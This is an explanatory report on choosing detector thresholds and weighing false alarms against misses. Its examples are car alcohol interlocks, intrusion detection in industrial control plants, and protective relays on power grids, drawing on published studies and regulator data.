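The false-positive rate matters far more than the value assigned to a life, and the price of the devices hardly matters. MADD quotes $150 to $200 for an early breath sensor. If carmakers put a $200 sensor in, say, 15 million new cars a year, the $3 billion cost would lower the break-even by about $13.

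Because new cars replace old ones slowly, IIHS expects a mandate to save only 1,071 lives a year within three years. The few cars with detectors would also produce few wrongful refusals, so the slow rollout lowers the break-even only if new cars account for a larger share of driving than of drunk-driving deaths.

A limit of 0.15 would almost never stop a legal driver and would already save 7,020 of the 10,158 lives. Lowering it to 0.08 would save the other 3,138, worth about $44 billion. If that step causes the 227 million wrongful refusals, each refusal must cost less than about $195 for the step to be worthwhile, compared with $730 for the rule as a whole. The ROC rule uses the slope of the curve because a policy can be worthwhile on average even when its last step is not.

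The cost of a refusal is poorly known. For most people it is probably a taxi fare and an hour of annoyance, well below $195, but a refusal could also lead to a death. In federal data on deaths in and around vehicles outside traffic, IIHS found an average of 20 a year from hypothermia and two from drowning. One roadside assistance company sends help 12 million times a year. Dividing the deaths by those calls gives about two deaths per million strandings. At that rate, refusals would kill around 400 people a year, adding about $26 to the cost of each refusal. This estimate is very crude because it mixes different years, some of those deaths may have had nothing to do with a stranded car, and it leaves out cases where the driver was taking someone to a hospital.

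Correct refusals can also lead to harm. NHTSA has asked whether a drunk person whose car won't start might walk home in the road, or get a sober friend to start it and then take the wheel. Each such case reduces the detector's benefit. On present evidence, 99.9 percent accuracy would probably be good enough to justify the detector in dollars. No such detector exists yet, and one that wrongly refused 1 percent of sober trips would be hard to justify.

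### A fixed false-alarm budget

Many engineers set a limit on false alarms, then choose the detector and threshold with the fewest misses within that limit, without estimating how much harm each type of error does. Statisticians call this the Neyman-Pearson rule.

If the water plant decides it can tolerate ten false alarms a year, its false-positive rate has to stay under about 0.1 percent. To set the threshold, engineers run the detector on genuine commands and raise the cutoff until few enough score above it. They don't need attack data or an estimate of the base rate for this step, which is very useful where attacks are rare and records of ordinary operation are plentiful.

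Setting a threshold to meet a ceiling on false alarms takes a lot of data from ordinary operation, because a threshold that just meets the ceiling on one sample will often break it on the next. Even if a test produces no false alarms, it takes about 3,000 independent genuine commands to be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below 0.1 percent. The plant collects that many in under four months. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million would take about 3 million commands, or 300 years of operation.

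A budget for false alarms implies a relative cost for the two errors. *Neyman-Pearson Multi-class Classification via Cost-sensitive Learning* (Tian and Feng, 2021) uses the fact that a problem with a ceiling on one error can usually be rewritten as one with a cost on each error. Suppose that raising the plant's budget from ten false alarms to 30 would catch one more forged command a year. If the plant keeps the budget at ten, it treats a missed forged command as less costly than 20 false alarms. If each false alarm leads to a $20 review, that values the miss at under $400, which contradicts the plant's own figure of $10,000. If each false alarm causes a shutdown, the budget may allow far too many.

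A designer can also set the ceiling on misses. In Tian and Feng's example of a disease test, telling a sick person they are healthy is the more serious error, so the statistician caps the rate of that error and minimizes the other. Much safety engineering works the same way, requiring the designer to meet a maximum failure rate before considering convenience.

When harmless and dangerous cases look too much alike, no single threshold can keep both error rates within their limits. *Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions* (Rava and Gang, 2026) describes a classifier that uses two thresholds, leaves the cases between them undecided, and is designed to keep the undecided share small. In a test on records used to predict whether defendants will reoffend, an ordinary Neyman-Pearson classifier kept the capped error below its 25 percent target, but the other error was well above 25 percent.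 With undecided cases allowed, both errors were typically below the target among the cases that received a decision. At a water plant, an operator could review the undecided commands. A circuit breaker must be either open or closed during any review, so it would need a default position for undecided cases.

Expected cost is the better guide when the costs are roughly known, there are many decisions and each false alarm costs about as much as the last. Intrusion alerts sent to a well-staffed team are an example. A false-alarm budget is better when false alarms do disproportionate damage beyond some number. Five needless shutdowns a year might cost five times as much as one, but at 50 the staff switch the detector off. The expected-cost formula can't represent this because it assigns every false alarm the same cost. A budget also suits a team with a fixed number of hours for checking alerts,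 or a plant that can't estimate how often attacks will occur.

A fixed false-alarm budget doesn't account for the cost of each error. A detector tuned to minimize misses within the budget will use all of it, even when the last few alarms aren't worth having. The budget also stays the same when a new hazard makes misses a hundred times worse. Engineers can avoid both problems by basing the budget on these costs and revising it when they change.

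### Objections to pricing mistakes

Engineers often don't know the costs of each error, which is the most common complaint about this approach. In *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments*, Provost and Fawcett address this by drawing the ROC curves of all the available detectors on one graph and stretching an imaginary string over the top of them. A detector whose curve never touches the string cannot be the best choice at any combination of costs and base rate, so engineers can discard it without knowing either. They keep the others and choose among them when they have better estimates. Flores and colleagues would instead ask experts for a plausible range of costs and average each detector's losses over that range.

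A range for the cost of an error is enough when every value in it leads to the same decision. If a review costs $20, it doesn't matter whether a missed attack costs $10,000 or $1 million, because either way an analyst should look at any alert with at least a 0.2 percent chance of being real. But if a false shutdown costs $1 million and a miss costs between $100,000 and $100 million, the threshold could be anywhere from 1 to 91 percent. The formula then shows only that the cost of a miss needs investigating. Switching to a cheaper response may be easier than narrowing that estimate.

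Expected cost can be misleading when a disaster is rare but ruinous. A one-in-a-million chance of losing $10 billion has the same expected cost as a certain loss of $10,000, but a company that can absorb a $10,000 loss may not survive a $10 billion one. The one-in-a-million estimate is probably also a guess, and if the true figure is one in 100,000, the expected cost is ten times higher. The disaster then dominates the calculation even though its probability is the least certain number in it. Elkan notes that costs need not be monetary, so an owner can assign ruin a far higher cost than its dollar value. Alternatively, the owner can set a maximum acceptable probability of disaster and minimize ordinary costs within that limit. Neither method improves the probability estimate, but the limit keeps a bad estimate of the size of the loss from dominating the choice of threshold.

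Any threshold that trades off stranding sober drivers against stopping drunk ones implies some price on lives, though many people object to setting one. AAA describes the official figure, $14.1 million, as an estimate of how much society will invest to prevent one potential death, not a price on any individual. In practice it is a price on small risks, so removing a one-in-100,000 chance of death is worth $141. Where both errors can kill, deaths can be compared without using money. On NHTSA's figures, the detector would cause more deaths than it prevents only if wrongful refusals killed more than about one sober driver in 19,000. That comparison leaves out every other harm a refusal does, and weighing those harms against deaths again requires a price on lives.

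The strongest remaining objection is that the organization setting the threshold may not bear all the losses. Howe and colleagues could add up analyst time and attack damage because one organization bears both, at least in the printing network. The losses from a utility's outage fall largely on its customers. The high-damage scenario in Howe and colleagues' work is meant to represent a utility that starts counting the losses of commercial and industrial customers as well. A utility that counts only its own losses will set its threshold too high for the town, and the formula will not correct this.

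Alcohol detectors that stop a car from starting make everyone on the road somewhat safer, but the wrongful refusals could fall on a few people. At an error rate of 0.1 percent, someone who drives three times a day would be wrongly refused about once a year if the errors were spread evenly. If the errors all came from one driver in a thousand, whose breath or work clothes always set off the sensor, that person could never drive. The average cost per refusal might come out the same in both cases, but hardly anyone would call them equally fair.

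Compensating wrongly refused drivers would help. A $50 ride for each of 227 million wrongful refusals would cost about $11 billion, or 7 percent of the benefit. IIHS suggests that, if necessary, cars could have a built-in way to summon help. A regulator could also cap how often a car may refuse the same sober driver. Confining the detectors to drivers with past alcohol convictions would spare nearly everyone else from wrongful refusals, but IIHS estimates that it would save 774 lives a year instead of 10,158.

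## Industrial plants: blocked commands, needless shutdowns and missed attacks

Unlike an alcohol detector, which can keep a car from starting, an intrusion detector in a factory or water plant may interrupt a running process, which can itself cause damage.

In an industrial plant, sensors report measurements, such as the level of a tank, to a programmable logic controller. The controller compares them with their target values and sends commands to pumps and valves, which change the next measurements. An attacker can forge the readings, forge the commands or reprogram the controller. Much of this equipment is old, hard to replace and too weak to run complex security software. Researchers have therefore focused much of their effort on intrusion detectors that plants can add to existing equipment, according to *On the Challenges of Holistic Intrusion Detection in ICS* (industrial control systems)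 by Lenz, Raab and colleagues (2026).

### How a detector watches a plant

A network detector usually receives a copy of the traffic from a switch, the device that connects the plant's computers. The detector records which machines exchange messages, how many they send and at what intervals. Controllers tend to send messages on a fixed schedule, so a change in timing may mean that an intruder is inserting or delaying them.

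Irregular message timing may also come from a bad radio link. Lenz and colleagues simulated a plant in which one connection carried a message about every 46 milliseconds. The standard deviation of that interval was 0.37 milliseconds over a cable and 1.47 milliseconds over a disturbed wireless channel, while the average hardly changed. Suppose engineers train a detector on the cable and have it flag every interval more than three standard deviations from the average. If the intervals follow a bell curve, the detector flags about 0.3 percent of messages on the cable and about 45 percent on the disturbed channel, with no attacker on either.

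A process detector checks whether the readings make physical sense. *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems*, by Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues, describes how a model predicts the next reading from earlier readings and commands, and the detector compares the prediction with the reading that arrives. The difference is called the residual. To predict a water tank's next level, the model subtracts the outflow from the inflow, divides the result by the tank's area and adds the current level. If the inlet valve is open and the reported level doesn't rise, something is wrong with the valve, the sensor or the messages.

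The simplest way to turn residuals into alarms is to flag any single residual above a threshold, which engineers call a stateless test. A stateful test accumulates evidence over time. One common version, CUSUM (for "cumulative sum"), keeps a running total S and updates it with each residual r:

new S = max(0, S + |r| − d)

Here d is an allowance for ordinary noise. Ordinary errors leave S near zero, but a small error that persists pushes it up. The detector raises an alarm when S passes the threshold, then resets S to zero.

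Urbina and colleagues tried both tests on a room-sized water treatment plant built for experiments. Its controller starts an acid pump when the pH rises above 7.05 and stops it when the pH falls below 6.95. They set each test to a false-alarm probability of 1 percent. When they forged high pH readings, so that the acid kept flowing, both tests raised an alarm. When they made the pump ignore its "off" commands and report that it had stopped, only the stateful test detected the attack.

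Attackers often target both the network and the process, so operators would ideally monitor both. Lenz and colleagues note that each additional detector needs its own training data and tuning, and that it is unclear how to combine the alerts. They tried to avoid the tuning by using a large language model to detect attacks in recordings from a water treatment testbed. Monitoring the whole process took more than the 96 gigabytes of graphics memory they had. On separate parts of the process, the model raised alarms almost constantly, except in one part where the readings varied little. It was also impossible to follow the reasoning behind an alarm, which made it hard to tell true alarms from false ones.

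Operators take longer to check an alarm they can't interpret, so a false one wastes more of their time. Wolsing, Wagner and colleagues, in *GeCos Replacing Experts*, designed a detector that operators can understand, and found that it performed on par with rules written by experts. MDU (2025), a Swedish university, lists high false-alarm rates, a lack of realistic data and the cost of test facilities among the reasons machine learning has been difficult to use in plants.

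### What a false alarm stops

The mildest arrangement sends an alarm to an analyst, who asks the control room whether someone really sent the command. Le and Stadler (2026), in *Learning Intrusion Response Strategies for OT Systems*, note that guidelines for operational technology leave the response to an intrusion largely to people. CISA also advises keeping a human in the loop when AI controls equipment.

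A wrongly blocked command has the same effect as a denial-of-service attack, in which an attacker keeps legitimate users from using a system. Suppose the controller in the water treatment plant sends "off" to the acid pump, and a prevention device mistakes the message for an attack and blocks it. The pump keeps adding acid to the water, as it did when Urbina and colleagues sabotaged it. In that plant, a pH below 5 damages the filter membranes, pipes and sensors.

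The harm from wrongly blocking a message depends on its content. Dropping one request for a temperature reading does almost no harm if another follows a second later. Engineers could exempt "off" commands from blocking, which would help with the acid pump but would also let through a dangerous command to turn off a cooling pump.

A plant can also isolate part of its network. Typically one zone holds the business computers, another the operators' workstations and a third the controllers. Cutting off the business computers usually leaves the physical process running. Cutting the link between the workstations and the controllers is more serious, because the controllers keep following their last instructions while the operators can no longer see the process or change it from their desks. If a false alarm causes this, the plant has to send people out to run equipment by hand until someone restores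 the link.

The last resort is to stop the process. The best-known example, the Colonial Pipeline shutdown, involved no machine learning. On May 7, 2021, an employee found a ransom note on a company computer. Criminals had encrypted part of the company's business network. Colonial stopped the entire pipeline, which carries about 45 percent of the fuel used on the US East Coast, because it feared the intruders could reach the controls. CISA and the FBI said a few days later that they had no indication the ransomware had spread to the control network. Colonial paid a ransom of about $4.4 million and began to restart the pipeline on May 12. By then, drivers were lining up for gasoline across the Southeast, and many stations had run out.

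The intrusion was real, but the shutdown was meant to prevent an attack on the controls, and as far as anyone knows none was under way. By the cost rule, stopping was still justified if there was a 10 percent chance of such an attack and it would have done ten times as much damage as the shutdown. The same rule would apply to every alarm from a classifier with the power to stop the pipeline, and even one false alarm a year would mean a fuel shortage every year.

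### Firewalls that aim never to block genuine traffic

Some researchers conclude that an intrusion prevention system (IPS), which blocks traffic, should make no false positives in a plant. Sayad Haghighi and Farivar (2020), in *A Machine Learning-based Approach to Build Zero False-Positive IPSs for Industrial IoT*, designed a firewall that learns rules from labeled traffic and rejects messages only by rules that match no genuine message in that data. Doubtful messages pass through to an intrusion detector, which can examine them more closely. This resembles the classifier with two thresholds, which leaves cases between them undecided.

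Sayad Haghighi and Farivar show that the obvious method, training an ordinary classifier with a much higher penalty for false positives than for misses, is fragile. In their examples, small changes in the penalties moved the boundary a long way, and a few genuine messages surrounded by attacks in the data could still be classified as attacks. Their own method keeps every genuine sample and drops attack samples instead. It begins with a small set of attacks that the classifier can separate perfectly from all the genuine traffic. It then adds more attacks, removes those that spoil the separation, and repeats. Five candidate sets go through this process in parallel and share the best result so far. The method uses a decision tree, a chain of yes-or-no questions, because firewall rules have the same form.

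The guarantee had a drawback on a set of power-system records with 1,861 normal samples and 3,415 attacks, although there were no false positives throughout.

| Rounds of training | Attacks caught | Attacks missed | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 320 | 3,095 | 91% |
| 100 | 2,211 | 1,204 | 35% |
| 500 | 3,231 | 184 | 5% |
| 1,000 | 3,353 | 62 | 2% |

These counts cover the whole dataset, and Sayad Haghighi and Farivar describe no separate test on traffic the firewall hadn't learned from. On another dataset, a widely used collection of network traffic from 1999, they noticed overfitting (learning the quirks of the examples) after the hundredth round. The last two rows, where the number of extra missed attacks looks trivial, may therefore show how well the tree memorized the data.

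The count of zero errors on normal samples has the same weakness, because the method is designed to produce that result on the data it learns from. Even if the 1,861 normal samples had been new to the firewall, zero errors would only show, with 95 percent confidence, that the true error rate was below about 0.16 percent. At the hypothetical water plant, with its 10,000 commands a year, a rate of 0.16 percent would mean about 16 wrongly blocked commands a year.

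The method also lets through, by design, any attack that looks like genuine traffic. If an intruder with a stolen password sends an ordinary command at an ordinary time, the message will look much like those the firewall must never block. The intrusion detector behind the firewall then has to find these attacks, which are the hardest to detect.

### Attacks that were not in the training data

Detectors that learn from labeled attacks have often scored close to 100 percent in published tests. In 2022, researchers left some types of attack out of the training data for several of these detectors, then tested the detectors on those types. For some types, the detection rate fell to between 3.2 and 14.7 percent. This is a serious weakness because few plants have records of real attacks to use for training.

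In the doctoral dissertation *On the Generalizability and Transferability of Industrial Intrusion Detection Research*, Wolsing (2026) traces the idea of combining detectors partly to a publication by Dominik Kus on this weakness. Wolsing reports that combining detectors can improve detection while reducing false positives, and that simple detectors can be effective, although most research pursues complex ones.

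The main alternative is to train a detector only on normal operation and have it flag whatever doesn't fit. This approach doesn't require examples of attacks. But the detector also flags harmless changes, such as a new maintenance routine, so a fair test has to limit how many false alarms are allowed.

Blakely (2026), in *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget*, ran such a test with 11 detectors, each trained only on undisturbed data. Some were statistical methods of the kind process engineers have used for decades, including principal component analysis, which learns how sensor readings usually vary together and flags combinations that break the pattern. Others were neural networks, and the rest learned dependencies or causal links between measurements. Blakely set the false-alarm budget at 0.1 percent before seeing any results. With one decision every 30 seconds,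 or 2,880 a day, this allows about three false alarms a day, compared with about 29 at 1 percent.

The detectors ran on data from the Tennessee Eastman simulator, a standard model of a chemical plant with 53 measured channels, and from a real test facility that circulates liquid sodium and has 143 channels. Blakely wrote programs that altered the recorded data as an attacker might, for example by making a sensor drift or replaying old readings, and applied the same programs to both processes. The table covers the second of four severity levels, at which the false values stay inside each channel's allowed range, so an ordinary limit alarm would not go off. The figures are the share of altered readings that the best detector in each family flagged.

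| Disturbance | Classical, simulator | Classical, sodium facility | Neural, simulator | Neural, sodium facility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False oscillation in a flow | 100% | 6% | 34% | 1% |
| Small changes that mimic an operator | 100% | 100% | 1% | 12% |
| Control loop driven toward instability | 100% | 100% | 90% | 1% |
| Related channels shifted together | 100% | 100% | 41% | 2% |
| Sensors that grow less precise | 100% | 100% | 79% | 0% |
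| Old readings replayed | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Slow drift with dropouts | 100% | 100% | 100% | 10% |

The neural networks lost nearly all the performance they had achieved on the simulator. The classical methods look almost unaffected, except on the flow oscillation, but each figure is the best result from four classical detectors on that row, and a plant can't choose its detector after seeing the attack. No detector caught the replayed readings on either process. Those readings were genuine when the sensors first sent them, so their values look normal. The Stuxnet malware, which sabotaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, replayed normal readings to hide the sabotage from operators.

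A detector with a low figure can still catch an attack, because Blakely counts individual readings. An hour-long attack covers 120 readings, so a detector that flags 12 percent of them raises about 14 alarms. Normal operation would produce one false alarm in eight hours.

The detectors' ranking carried over from the simulator to the sodium facility better than their detection rates did, although about 22 percent of pairs of detectors swapped order. Blakely claims only a positive association, since some versions of the statistical test left a fair probability that it was due to chance. Rankings agreed less between two kinds of disturbance in the same plant than between the two plants. An engineer choosing a detector may therefore learn more by deciding which attacks to worry about than by finding a test plant similar to their own.

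One detector, which looks for sudden changes, did no better than chance when Blakely shifted a sensor by a constant amount, because the differences between successive readings stayed the same. It gave a frozen sensor a lower anomaly score than a healthy one, because a healthy sensor's readings always contain some noise. Principal component analysis separated the frozen sensor from normal data perfectly. This is a good reason to run detectors that measure different things, but together they have to stay within the same limit on false alarms. If either of two detectors can raise an alarm and each is allowed the full 0.1 percent, the staff may get six false alarms a day. Requiring both to agree reduces false alarms, but the system then misses any attack that one of them can't detect.

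Because Blakely compared one simulated chemical plant with one real sodium loop, the experiment can't show whether the simulation or the difference in processes caused the drop. It does show that a good score on a simulator is weak evidence about a real plant, which agrees with an earlier benchmark of 30 methods on ordinary faults. Blakely also set the thresholds on the detectors' training data, so the real number of false alarms might be higher than three a day. Both processes ran almost entirely in steady operation, and Blakely expects neural networks to do better in plants that often start up, shut down or change products.

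### How far an undetected attacker can push

The disturbances in Blakely's test did not adapt to the detector. Urbina and colleagues assume a stronger attacker, who knows the detector's model, test and threshold and always stays just below that threshold. The detection rate against this attacker is zero at every threshold, so an ROC curve is not useful. They ask instead how much damage the attacker can do without setting off an alarm.

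Their measure is a curve whose vertical axis shows how far an undetected attacker can move a quantity, such as water level or pH, per unit of time. The horizontal axis shows the expected time between false alarms. A tighter threshold reduces how fast the attacker can move the quantity but produces more false alarms. One detector is better than another if it limits the attacker to slower changes for the same time between false alarms.

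Urbina and colleagues prefer the time between false alarms to the false-positive rate because the number of false alarms a rate produces depends on how often the detector decides. At a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent, a detector raises about 86 false alarms a day if it decides every second and about three if it decides every 30 seconds.

In one tank from their test plant, the controller closes the inlet when the reported level reaches 80 centimeters, and the tank overflows at 110. The other numbers in this example are invented. The level is 50 centimeters when the inlet opens and then rises 1 centimeter a minute. A reading arrives every minute, and in normal operation the residuals follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.2 centimeters.

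The attacker controls the level sensor and reports a level that rises too slowly, so the inlet stays open. With a stateless threshold of 0.6 centimeters, each reading can fall 0.6 centimeters short of the prediction without an alarm. The reported level then rises 0.4 centimeters a minute and takes 75 minutes to reach 80 centimeters, but the tank overflows after 60 minutes. With a threshold of 0.4 centimeters, the reported level reaches 80 centimeters after 50 minutes, when the real level is 100 centimeters, so the tank does not overflow. But ordinary noise now triggers a false alarm every 22 minutes.

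Suppose the plant uses CUSUM, with an allowance d of 0.25 centimeters and a threshold of 1. The attacker can use up the threshold with the first reading, by reporting it 1.25 centimeters too low. After that S stands at 1, and each further reading can fall only 0.25 short. The reported level reaches 80 after 42 minutes, when the real level is 92.

| Test | Average time between false alarms | Real level when the inlet closes |
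|---|---|---|
| Stateless, threshold 0.6 cm | 6 hours | none: the tank overflows first |
| Stateless, threshold 0.5 cm | 80 minutes | 110 cm, the brim |
| Stateless, threshold 0.4 cm | 22 minutes | 100 cm |
| CUSUM, threshold 1 cm | more than 4 days | 92 cm |

CUSUM, which sums errors over time, does better on both measures. A single reading has to be far off to stand out from the noise, but errors that keep the same sign or size from one reading to the next soon add up.

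However, the stateful test limits only how fast the reported level can drift from the true one. If the water rose by 0.3 centimeters a minute, the attacker could hide 0.25 centimeters of that rise each minute, and the tank would overflow after 200 minutes while the screen showed 59 centimeters. Any threshold that prevented this would cause many more false alarms. A float switch near the brim, wired directly to the inlet valve, would be a cheap way to prevent the overflow, provided the attacker can't reach it through the network.

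The real experiment gave the same result. Urbina and colleagues ran 20 undetected attacks of about 40 minutes each on their tank. With the stateless test, the attacker could spill a large amount of water unless the threshold was low enough to cause a great many false alarms. The stateful test prevented the spill at a setting with one false alarm every 170 minutes. This rate, which they call tolerable, amounts to eight or nine false alarms a day from a single tank. An analyst might be able to handle that many, but it would be far too many if each one closed a valve. The rate is also based on only about three false alarms in eight hours of normal operation.

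The acid experiment was less reassuring, because with enough time the attacker could always push the pH below 5. At settings that would produce a false alarm every couple of minutes or more often, this took more than five minutes against the most detailed of three models and under three minutes against the other two. That time is more useful to engineers here than a detection rate, because it is how long they have to arrange some other protection.

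The stateful test also did better on recordings from a large working water utility. Urbina and colleagues found there that an attacker could do less undetected against a model of two closely related signals than against a model of one. The two-signal model has this advantage only if the attacker has compromised just one of the signals. An attacker who controls every sensor and pump can report what the model predicts while doing anything to the process.

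### Letting software choose the response

Attackers can act faster than analysts, so researchers are also trying to automate the response. Le and Stadler built a software replica of a plant with two water tanks, their controllers and three computers that operators use to run them. An attacker starts in the business network and tries to reach the tanks. Every 30 seconds, the defending program counts the messages passing between parts of the network and picks an action. It can wait, reset one computer, reset one tank's control process, or reset everything. A reset reboots the machine and changes its address and passwords, which throws the attacker out but may briefly disrupt operations.

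The program estimates the probability that the attacker has reached each computer and each tank, rather than raising a single yes-or-no alarm. It learns by trial and error, in a simulation, which actions keep its total penalty low. Each 30-second step with a corrupted tank adds 10 points, and a step in which the attacker has learned to control the tanks from one of the computers adds 3.5. Resetting a computer adds 2 points, resetting a tank's process 3, and resetting everything 12. The reset penalties discourage needless resets, as a penalty for false alarms would.

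For comparison, Le and Stadler tried a fixed rule that resets a tank's process when the expected penalty for leaving it alone for one step exceeds the penalty for resetting it. With their numbers, the rule resets the process when the probability of corruption passes 30 percent. The learned strategy had a lower total penalty in simulation. It takes later steps into account, and a tank that stays corrupted adds 10 points at every step. In the replica of the plant, the best version performed almost as well as a program that had full information about the attacker's moves.

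The comparison is weak evidence about false alarms in a real plant, because every run lasted 50 minutes and included an attacker. A real plant may go years without an attack, and a program that has learned to expect one every hour will probably reset healthy machines too readily. Le and Stadler report the total cost, which doesn't separate needless resets from useful ones. They also say that their work does not yet consider operational safety, and resetting a tank's process adds three points to the total cost whether the tank is half empty or about to overflow.

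Urbina and colleagues describe earlier work on limiting the harm a false response can do. When a detector suspected an attack on the sensors, the controller stopped using their readings and estimated the state of the process from its own commands. The researchers checked that a switch triggered by a false alarm could never drive the process into an unsafe state. In the tank example, the controller would time the filling instead of trusting the level sensor. If its estimate of the inflow were 2 percent off, the error after an hour would be 1.2 centimeters, within the 30-centimeter margin. Because this response adds so little error, the plant can tolerate a detector with many false alarms, at least until someone has checked the sensor.

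## Power grids: disconnecting healthy lines and missing faults

When lightning strikes a transmission line or a tree touches it, current escapes to the ground or flows between wires that should be separate. Engineers call this short circuit a fault. The current can rise to many times its normal level and damage equipment until something interrupts it. A protective relay measures the line's current and voltage, and when the measurements look like a fault, it signals a circuit breaker to open and disconnect the line. Schweitzer, Whitehead and colleagues (2011), in *Line Protection*, allow six cycles of alternating current for the whole process. That is a tenth of a second in North America, which leaves no time for anyone to check a sensor before the equipment has to act.

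A false trip disconnects a healthy line. The power it was carrying shifts at once to neighboring lines, which may overload and trip in turn. After a missed trip, the fault current keeps flowing until relays farther away detect it and open their own breakers. That stops the current, but it also cuts off the healthy equipment in between. Relay engineers call freedom from false trips "security" and freedom from missed trips "dependability". (Security in this sense has nothing to do with attackers.)

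False trips have contributed to some of the largest blackouts in North America. Sticht (2021), in *Investigation of Misoperations on the North American BPS* (the bulk power system), recounts that the 1965 Northeast blackout began when a relay with a faulty setting tripped a 230-kilovolt line. Other heavily loaded lines then failed, and about 30 million people lost power. In 2003, relays that cover distant faults as a backup for other relays helped spread a blackout that hit about 50 million people. These relays can trip a heavily loaded line because its electrical measurements can resemble those of a distant fault.

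### How often today's relays get it wrong

Most relays in service apply fixed rules with settings that engineers choose. In North America, their owners must report every misoperation, meaning a false trip, a missed trip, or a trip so slow that other equipment's protection had to operate. NERC sets and enforces reliability standards for the grid, and its *2025 State of Reliability* (2025) reports 1,085 misoperations and 19,370 protection system operations in 2024, a rate of 5.6 percent. The count of misoperations was the lowest in five years. For the western grid, WECC's *Reliability and Security Indicator Dashboard* (2026) reports 53 misoperations and 1,223 operations in the last quarter of 2025, a rate of 4.3 percent. Six of the 53 were missed or slow trips during a fault, more than in a typical quarter.

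False trips are much more common than missed trips. In NERC's records from 2016 to 2020, Sticht found that 95.5 percent of misoperations were false trips, 3.1 percent were missed trips and 1.4 percent were slow trips. Schweitzer and colleagues cite a study of one utility where false trips outnumbered missed ones by only about five to one. NERC's definition may explain part of the difference between these findings. It covers all the relays that protect a piece of equipment together, so if one relay fails and another trips in time, the failure doesn't count as a misoperation.

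The misoperation rate divides misoperations by the number of trips, whereas a false-positive rate would divide false trips by the number of times a relay could have tripped needlessly. Since most misoperations are false trips, the misoperation rate is close to the share of trips that were wrong (one minus precision). It therefore depends on how often real faults occur, and a utility that prevents faults can raise its rate even if its relays work as well as before. ReliabilityFirst's *2025 Misoperation Assessment* (2025), from the regulator for part of the Midwest and Mid-Atlantic, finds higher rates in the first and last quarters, when there are fewer trips. In the fall, lightning and vegetation cause fewer outages. The Northeast had a rate of 12 percent in 2024, partly because the number of trips had fallen. NERC thinks better tree trimming may be one reason for the drop.

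NERC counts about 30,000 transmission circuits above 100 kilovolts, and in Sticht's data false trips of lines made up about 55 percent of all misoperations. That works out to about 600 false trips a year, or about one every 50 years for a given line. The miss rate is harder to estimate because nobody publishes a count of faults. If nearly all the correct operations in WECC's quarter were responses to faults, relays missed about one fault in 200 or cleared it too slowly.

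Many of these errors come from human mistakes rather than from the difficulty of recognizing a fault. NERC attributes 43 percent of the 2024 misoperations to human performance. Incorrect settings are the largest part of that, at 26 percent of all misoperations. A relay's settings include its thresholds, so often someone had set a threshold incorrectly.

### Why the rarer error counts for more

WECC treats a missed trip as more severe than a false one because the fault stays on the system longer than engineers designed for, and remote protection has to clear it. Grid planners normally allow for the loss of any single line, so most false trips do not interrupt customers' power.

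NERC's *Misoperations Impact Score* quantifies this judgment. The type of error makes up 40 percent of the score, the voltage 30 percent, the equipment 20 percent and the cause 10 percent. A missed or slow trip during a fault gets 1.0 for type. A false trip gets 0.667 if it happens during a fault on other equipment and 0.333 if there is no fault. ReliabilityFirst describes a 2024 case that scored 0.94 out of 1. A generator connected at 345 kilovolts did not trip during a fault because of an error a crew had left behind, and the fault could have damaged the generator. If the same mistake had tripped the generator when there was no fault, the score would have been 0.67.

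NERC doesn't explain why it counts a false trip during a fault as twice as bad as one without a fault. A likely reason is that the grid loses a healthy piece of equipment at the same time as the faulted one. False trips during faults are also the most common type of misoperation, at 52 percent of Sticht's total.

False trips still account for about 92 percent of the total after Sticht's percentages are weighted by type of error. NERC means the score for following trends and comparing companies, and the weights don't estimate harm, so this result doesn't show that engineers should raise every relay's threshold. A false trip on a quiet night may do almost no harm while a missed fault destroys a transformer, a far bigger difference than the three-to-one ratio of the weights. On a hot afternoon with every line near its limit, the false trip could be the worse of the two. Relay misoperations contributed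 to 34 of the 60 transmission-related events that NERC analyzed for 2024.

### Three learned detectors with nearly the same score

Researchers hope machine learning can detect faults faster and find those that conventional relays handle badly, such as high-resistance faults, which draw little current. Oelhaf, Kordowich and colleagues (2026), in *Protection-Oriented Assessment of Machine Learning-Based Fault Detection in Power Systems*, tested such detectors on 9,022 simulated faults on a 90-kilovolt line with two parallel circuits. Each one-second simulation records 48 channels of current and voltage from eight relay locations. The faults vary in type, position, duration and resistance.

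The detectors judge a window of the latest 20 milliseconds, and they make a new decision every 2.5 milliseconds. Oelhaf and colleagues sort the windows into five kinds by when they end:

- Deep pre-fault windows end at least 40 milliseconds before the fault.
- Near pre-fault windows end within the last 40 milliseconds before it.
- The fault-onset window is the first to end once the fault has begun, so it may contain only a sliver of the fault.
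- Developed-fault windows are the later ones that end while the fault lasts.
- Post-clearing windows end at least 20 milliseconds after the fault is over.

A positive result is correct in the onset and developed-fault windows and a false alarm in the other three kinds.

Oelhaf and colleagues trained three detectors. The first uses boosted decision trees, in which each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones, and the second uses logistic regression, a simple weighted sum. Both take as input the same 304 quantities that engineers calculate from the waveforms, such as peak current. The third is a small neural network that takes the raw waveforms. For reference, they added a rule without machine learning that measures how unbalanced the three phases of the current are.

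Each detector's threshold was set to allow at most one false alarm per 1,000 healthy windows, and misses were counted only in developed-fault windows. The threshold was chosen on episodes set aside from training, then applied unchanged to other episodes. The average false-alarm rate across all runs stayed within the limit, but 17 of the 60 runs exceeded it, the worst by a factor of 1.9.

| Detector | AUC | Developed-fault windows missed | Onset windows missed | Faults not detected within 40 ms | Episodes with a false alarm after clearing |
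|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 0.99999 | 0.007% | 2.1% | 0% | 11.3% |
| Neural network | 0.9997 | 0.008% | 10.8% | 0% | 12.7% |
| Logistic regression | 0.9993 | 1.99% | 29.3% | 0.23% | 16.8% |
| Unbalance rule | 0.970 | 38.3% | 99.97% | 25.5% | 19.1% |

AUC, the area under the ROC curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen fault window scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy one. The three learned detectors have practically identical AUCs, yet logistic regression misses about 280 times as many developed-fault windows as the boosted trees. AUC averages the detection rate over every possible false-positive rate, including rates of 10 or 50 percent, which are far too high for a relay in service. The budget limits the detectors to a false-positive rate of at most 0.1 percent, and differences in that range barely change the average.

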